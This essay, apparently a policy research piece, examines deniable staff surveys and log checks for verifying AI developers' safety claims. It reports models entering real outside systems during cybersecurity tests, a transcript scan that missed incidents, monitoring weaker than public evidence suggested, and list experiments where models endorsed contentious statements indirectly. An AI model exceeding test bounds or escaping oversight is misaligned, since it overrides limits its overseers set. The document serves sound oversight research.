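The auditor should randomly assign each person to direct questions or hard garbling. Hard garbling is the best candidate among the indirect methods because it doesn't rely on respondents to follow the instructions of a die roll, and it loses little precision when the number of garbled records is fixed. But it has had only one full published test in a workplace, so the auditor should measure whether it changes people's answers at this company.

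People with the garbled version would read, "For each question, the system will record 'yes' for one in five people, whatever they answer. If you answer 'yes', it will always record 'yes'." Both groups should otherwise get the same privacy promises, because different promises might explain any difference in their answers, as they may have done in Bangladesh.

The system has to pick a new fifth of the records for each question. If it used the same fifth throughout, those records would show "yes" to every question, and a "yes" in any record with mixed answers would have to be real. Picking a new fifth each time creates a different risk. Only one record in 125 would show a false "yes" to all of the first three questions, so anyone who really had seen all three things would stand out. Storing each question's answers separately removes this risk, but the auditor then can't count how many people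 said "yes" to at least one question unless the system does so before separating the answers.

If 10% of people had something to report and half of them denied it when asked directly, the auditor would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the versions with 500 people answering each, and about a one in three chance with 150.

### The pilot and the analysis

The auditor should first run a pilot, preferably with recent former employees so that current staff do not see the questions early. The pilot should test understanding with a question such as "If you answer 'no', what might the system record?" Asking people whether they understood is not enough, because respondents to crosswise surveys rated their own understanding highly and still produced false positives. If the failure rate on the test question among engineers is anywhere near the 8.8% found in Bangladesh, the instructions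 need rewriting.

Before the survey opens, the auditor should publish the questions, the formulas, the groups to be compared and how it will account for people who don't answer. Blanchard and Gabasova recommend showing staff such a plan, partly because it stops researchers from searching the data for interesting patterns. Publishing the plan also stops the company from choosing its own standard after the survey. At the Watts Bar nuclear plant, the regulator found no clear or independent criteria for deciding whether the safety culture was good enough.

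The plan should also set a minimum size for any group that gets its own result. A sensible minimum is 100 respondents, because estimates for smaller groups are too imprecise to guide decisions, and managers may guess who said what. At many developers, this would rule out separate results for the safety team. The auditor also has to check that nobody can work out a smaller group's result by subtracting one published result from another.

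### If someone describes an urgent danger

The auditor can't tell from a "yes" which model or test the person had in mind, and so can't act on it directly. If many people say "yes" to the second question, the company could recheck a random sample of completed evaluations without questioning anyone.

A respondent may still want to warn the auditor that a dangerous model is about to launch. The survey should end with a link to a separate, confidential channel, with an explanation, shown before anyone types, of what the auditor will do. For example, the auditor might pass any credible warning of serious harm to a named board member within a day and, where the law provides for it, to a regulator. If only three people know about the danger, the auditor can't promise that the company won't guess who gave the warning. The railways' reporting system had to add a faster route for urgent hazards later,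 but a new survey could include one from the start.

### Legal and technical risks to respondents

A "yes" reveals almost nothing about a company's technology, but staff who have signed confidentiality agreements may not be sure of this. The developer should waive those agreements in writing for answers to the survey and reports to its channel, and promise not to try to identify anyone. Contractors need the same promise from the agency that employs them. Whistleblowing laws would protect only some of these people and only some of what they might say.

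A court could also order the auditor to hand over its data, and a promise of confidentiality may not prevent that. The best protection is not to store anything that would identify respondents.

Data protection law leads to the same conclusion. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, truly anonymous answers are not personal data, but answers with names replaced by codes still are if someone can link them to a person. A garbled answer stored with a name is also personal data, however deniable it is. People normally have rights to see and delete their data, but they can't exercise them if the system cannot find their answers, so respondents should know before they submit that they can't withdraw afterwards.

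Metadata can identify respondents even when their answers don't. A company may monitor its laptops and network, so staff should answer on their own devices at home, as AIWI advises. The auditor should not record the time of each response. The auditor should also send reminders to everyone, because sending them only to people who have not answered, as Morrow and colleagues did, requires a record of who has answered.

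Writing style could identify respondents especially easily at an AI developer, which has years of its employees' messages and language models that could compare them with an anonymous comment. The main survey should therefore have no free-text box. In the confidential channel, the auditor can summarise reports in its own words before passing them on. Staff who want to disguise their style should not use their employer's chatbot, since the company might then hold the original text.

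### The case for a plain anonymous survey

All of this might be unnecessarily complicated. A trusted outsider could simply ask everyone the same direct questions, without names, and publish the totals.

The best argument for relying on anonymity without garbling is that both require employees to trust the outsider running the survey. An employee who suspects the outsider of logging her answers has no reason to believe that it garbles them. If she does trust it, and it keeps no names and reports no results for small groups, garbling adds little protection. A system that changes people's answers may even make engineers more suspicious.

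The industrial cases also support this view. Workers at Transocean and Watts Bar said in ordinary surveys that people feared reprisals, and Watts Bar's staff added more than a thousand comments that a yes-or-no survey could not have collected. Better privacy would not have made TVA's plan work or produced Transocean's report sooner.

But those workers mostly described a climate of fear, which is easier to admit than a specific shortcut that could get a colleague fired. None of the accountants in Gibson and Frakes's small survey directly admitted to signing off unfinished work. Garbling also protects respondents if their answers later leak from an honest outsider, and it makes an order to answer "no" impossible to enforce.

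The plain survey is the better choice for a developer that expects fewer than about 1,000 responses, because splitting the staff between two versions would leave too few people to show whether garbling helps. A larger developer can try both versions in the first round. If the garbled version produces clearly more reports and the placebo stays near zero, the auditor should keep the garbled version. If the two versions agree, the auditor can drop the garbling, although the agreement could also mean that staff distrusted both equally.

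## What could an outside verifier conclude from the answers?

An outside verifier can usually learn more from a high estimate than from a low one. If many staff say they saw a safety test stopped early without the release approvers knowing, and almost nobody reports a fire that never happened, the developer probably has an undisclosed problem. A low estimate could mean either that few staff saw such a test or that few will admit it.

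### Safety or silence?

Suppose a verifier directly asks 400 staff at each of two developers whether they have seen an unreported shortcut. At the first, 15% have, but three-quarters of those who have conceal it. At the second, only 4% have, and they all say so. The verifier can expect 15 "yes" answers from the first developer and 16 from the second. Surveying more people would barely help, because the developers differ mainly in candour.

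If nobody says "yes" falsely, then

recorded share = true share × share of those people who admit it

A survey result of 4% means a true share of 4% if everyone with something to report admits it, 8% if half do, and 16% if a quarter do. The verifier should publish that range and say which admission rates she finds plausible. If she calls the company safe because of the 4%, she is assuming everyone told the truth.

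Refusals are ambiguous too. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, chose "prefer not to answer" when the Future of Life Institute asked about its whistleblowing policy. It may not have had a policy, or it may not have wanted to discuss one with an outsider.

A high result is easier to interpret. Suppose 60 of the 400 staff (15%) say they saw an unreported shortcut, and none report the fire. Careless answers are unlikely to explain more than about one of the 15 percentage points. Exaggeration is still possible, but if the true share were 4%, about 44 people would have had to invent a sighting. The verifier can reasonably conclude that at least one shortcut went unreported and that many people know about it. She can't conclude that the developer shortened 15% of its tests, since all 60 people may have seen the same shortcut.

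### How a company could distort the result

Managers could tell staff to answer "no", but a subtler message would be harder to object to. For example, before the survey opens, the legal team might remind everyone that a test with a reduced scope does not count as one that stopped early. Garbling makes an order to answer "no" unenforceable, but it doesn't help if staff accept the legal team's definition and answer "no" sincerely. To guard against this, the verifier can keep the questions from management until the survey opens and write the announcement herself. She can also ask respondents whether anyone at work suggested how to answer.

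A survey's timing can hide a problem even if everyone answers truthfully. If a company launches a model on 1 June and schedules a survey about the past three months for October, the survey will miss tests it rushed in May. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside four developers, covered 16 February to 16 March. Any assessment needs a fixed period, but a company that knows the dates in advance could postpone awkward work until afterwards. The verifier should therefore choose the dates or ask about the three months before each major release.

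The company could also choose who gets the survey. If the true share among 400 technical staff is 10%, adding 1,600 people from sales and administration who saw nothing would lower the share to 2%. The verifier can prevent this by building the list from records of who has access to the evaluation systems, and by publishing the result for technical staff separately.

Finally, the company could withhold the result, as institutions did in aviation and sport. The remedy is a contract that lets the verifier publish the totals without the company's approval.

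### What METR could and could not see

METR's work with Anthropic is one of the most developed examples of outside review at an AI developer. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which roughly means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

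The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models' abilities were still limited, not because its safeguards were strong. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

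A reviewer who has only the company's report cannot see what its authors didn't know or chose to leave out. Staff could fill some of those gaps. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company reviews models before using them internally, how colleagues check code changes, and how the company monitors its AI agents. Employees may know whether the reviews happened as described, whether colleagues approve code they have barely read, and whether anyone follows up on the monitors' alerts. Anthropic also argues that severe misalignment it has not noticed is very unlikely. Staff testimony would be much less useful for checking that claim, because staff would not have noticed the misalignment either.

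Other METR assessments have used staff evidence to different degrees. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. A METR team also spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that this team used employee surveys and interviewed roughly 15 people.

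Those interviews were about the pace of research, which staff have less reason to hide than a skipped test. Fifteen interviews would be a poor way to look for shortcuts. If 40 of 400 staff knew of one, a random sample of 15 would have a 20% chance of including none of them. If the company chose the 15, the chance could be much higher.

The longer study led METR to a less reassuring view than Anthropic's on one point. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic told METR it was removing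 information that could help other developers move faster. That reason would not apply to a survey result, since knowing that, say, 10% of Anthropic's staff kept quiet about something would not help a rival train a model.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and lawyer-client confidential material. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified.

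Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few people, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. Such ties matter for candour as well as independence. An engineer may hesitate to tell an embedded evaluator about her team lead if the evaluator and the team lead are friends, or if the evaluator takes notes on a laptop issued by the engineer's employer. She could still disclose her concern in an anonymous or deniable survey.

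### Do proposals for auditing mention these methods?

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September.

More access will not help an outside verifier much if the company has made no checkable claim. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify. A staff survey could test a narrow claim, such as "no planned safety test was stopped early without the release approvers knowing", but not a claim that a model is safe.

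Researchers have also proposed more demanding systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) calls for auditors to have deep access to companies' non-public information. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways for states to check that others are keeping to an agreement. Some rely on AI chips or devices attached to them, and others rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Neither abstract mentions randomized response, list experiments or hard garbling. Richter and Kusner's work on whistleblowers comes closer, but it adds randomness to the choice of inspections rather than to people's answers.

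Surveys would probably be less useful for checking a treaty than for auditing a company. If a government runs a secret training project, perhaps 20 of a developer's 5,000 staff know about it. A random sample of 400 would include fewer than two of them on average, too few for any of these methods to detect. Staff at an undeclared site would not be on the survey list. Respondents might fear prison as well as dismissal, and answering a foreign inspector's questions could look like spying. A whistleblower programme suits this case better because a single person with documents may be enough to expose the project.

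### From a "yes" to proof

A single deniable "yes" can't prove that a company broke a rule, because the survey system may have generated it. The total can prove that some people chose "yes" themselves, and how many at minimum. If hard garbling set exactly 80 of 400 records to "yes" and the file contains 112 "yes" records, at least 32 people gave that answer. But the verifier does not know who they are, which test they had in mind, or whether the company had promised to run it. A regulator would need all of that to show that the developer had violated its own safety framework.

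A high result can justify looking for that evidence. The verifier could request the plans and release files for a random sample of evaluations and compare them with computer logs showing when each test started and stopped. If a release file lists a test as complete but the logs show that it ended after eight of 21 days, she has evidence that does not depend on the survey. She could then interview everyone who worked on that evaluation, including the team lead, who may have a good explanation. She should not single out people whose recorded answer was "yes".

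The verifier also needs the power to start this process. In the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire, xAI said its whistleblowing function needed management's approval before investigating a report. If following up on a survey result needs the same approval, managers could stop the inquiry before anyone requests a document. The contract should specify in advance which result triggers which check.

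### What logs miss and what staff miss

Anthropic's investigations show that a search of logs can reveal a lot but can also easily miss incidents. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which its models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The company found that set in August while gathering material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January.

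Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. No staff survey could cover that many transcripts, and Anthropic's account gives no sign that any employee had known about the fourth incident.

Staff may know about other things that leave little trace on a computer:

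| What happened | Computer logs | Staff survey |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent escapes a test and nobody notices | May show it | Cannot show it |
| A test stops after eight days | Show when it stopped | Can show that people knew and kept quiet |
| A team drops a planned test before it starts | Show it only if someone recorded the plan | Can show it |
| A manager tells someone not to write down a problem | Probably show nothing | Can show it |

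The verifier can also use logs to judge how honestly staff answered the survey. Suppose the logs show that 10% of a developer's staff worked on tests that stopped early but were listed as complete in the release files. In a random sample of 400 staff, only 2.5% say they saw such a test. If everyone involved noticed, about a quarter of them admitted it. Applying the same admission rate to a question that can't be checked against logs, such as whether anyone discouraged reporting, would raise a result of 4% to 16%.

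That correction is rough. Chance alone leaves both the admission rate and the corrected figure anywhere between about 10% and 40%. Some people may not have noticed that their test stopped early, and others may find one question easier to answer honestly than another. Still, a measured admission rate is better than a guess. The verifier should do the log check before telling the company which tests she is looking at, so that nobody can prepare the staff.

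### Can a verifier ask the AI model?

If AI agents are the only witnesses to some incidents, a verifier might consider surveying them too. In *Hidden Topics*, Chupilkin (2026) tried list experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5. Each model was given four statements about science or arithmetic, two true and two false, and reported how many it agreed with. In other runs, the list also included a contentious statement, such as "Mass surveillance can sometimes be justified." Chupilkin ran each version 100 times per model.

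Adding the statement about surveillance raised the average count for all three models. Claude and Gemini also gave higher counts when the extra statement concerned torture, discrimination or a first nuclear strike, although Claude never endorsed any of the four statements when asked directly. Adding a placebo statement, that the Sun rises in the West, had no detectable effect, so the longer list alone did not explain the results.

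Chupilkin interprets the gap as a sign of tendencies that direct questions miss, but cautions against treating it as the models' "true beliefs". The list probably did not hide anything. A model that knows basic science should always count two statements on the short list, so a "three" on the long one reveals agreement with the contentious statement. The models may have answered differently because the format was unusual rather than because it seemed to conceal their answers.

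The models judged general statements and did not describe anything they had seen, so their answers are not testimony about an incident. Asking one model 100 times is also not the same as asking 100 witnesses, so the share of "yes" answers doesn't measure how many incidents occurred. A model usually has no record of its other sessions unless someone supplies one. If a verifier gives it the logs, it may help her find the lines that show what went wrong, but the evidence is still the logs rather than the model's answer.

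### Would penalties destroy candour?

If a bad result brings a fine or a low ranking, managers gain a reason to press staff for "no" answers, as at Watts Bar, and staff who want to protect the company gain a reason to give them. The survey might then mostly measure how well each company controls its staff.

Rankings can mislead even without pressure because the companies that hide the most can look the safest, as with construction injuries. AIWI's survey avoids this problem by not ranking companies.

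But if a survey has no consequences, employees who expect nothing to change have little reason to take even a small risk by answering honestly, and a company could publish bad results every year without fixing anything.

A regulator could penalise interference with the survey instead of its result, by fining a company for coaching staff, leaving people off the list or trying to identify respondents. It could also require the company to publish whatever the survey finds. A high percentage would then lead to record checks, and any penalty for a broken commitment would depend on what those checks proved. This may not reassure staff much, since an honest "yes" could still start the process that ends in a fine. But managers could not avoid a penalty just by getting a low number.

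Developers have even less to gain from silencing staff if they expect the verifier to check some records at every company, whatever its survey result. If a developer ran 200 evaluations and secretly shortened ten, a random check of 20 would have about a two in three chance of catching at least one. Finding a shortened evaluation after a reassuring survey would suggest that staff had been afraid to answer.
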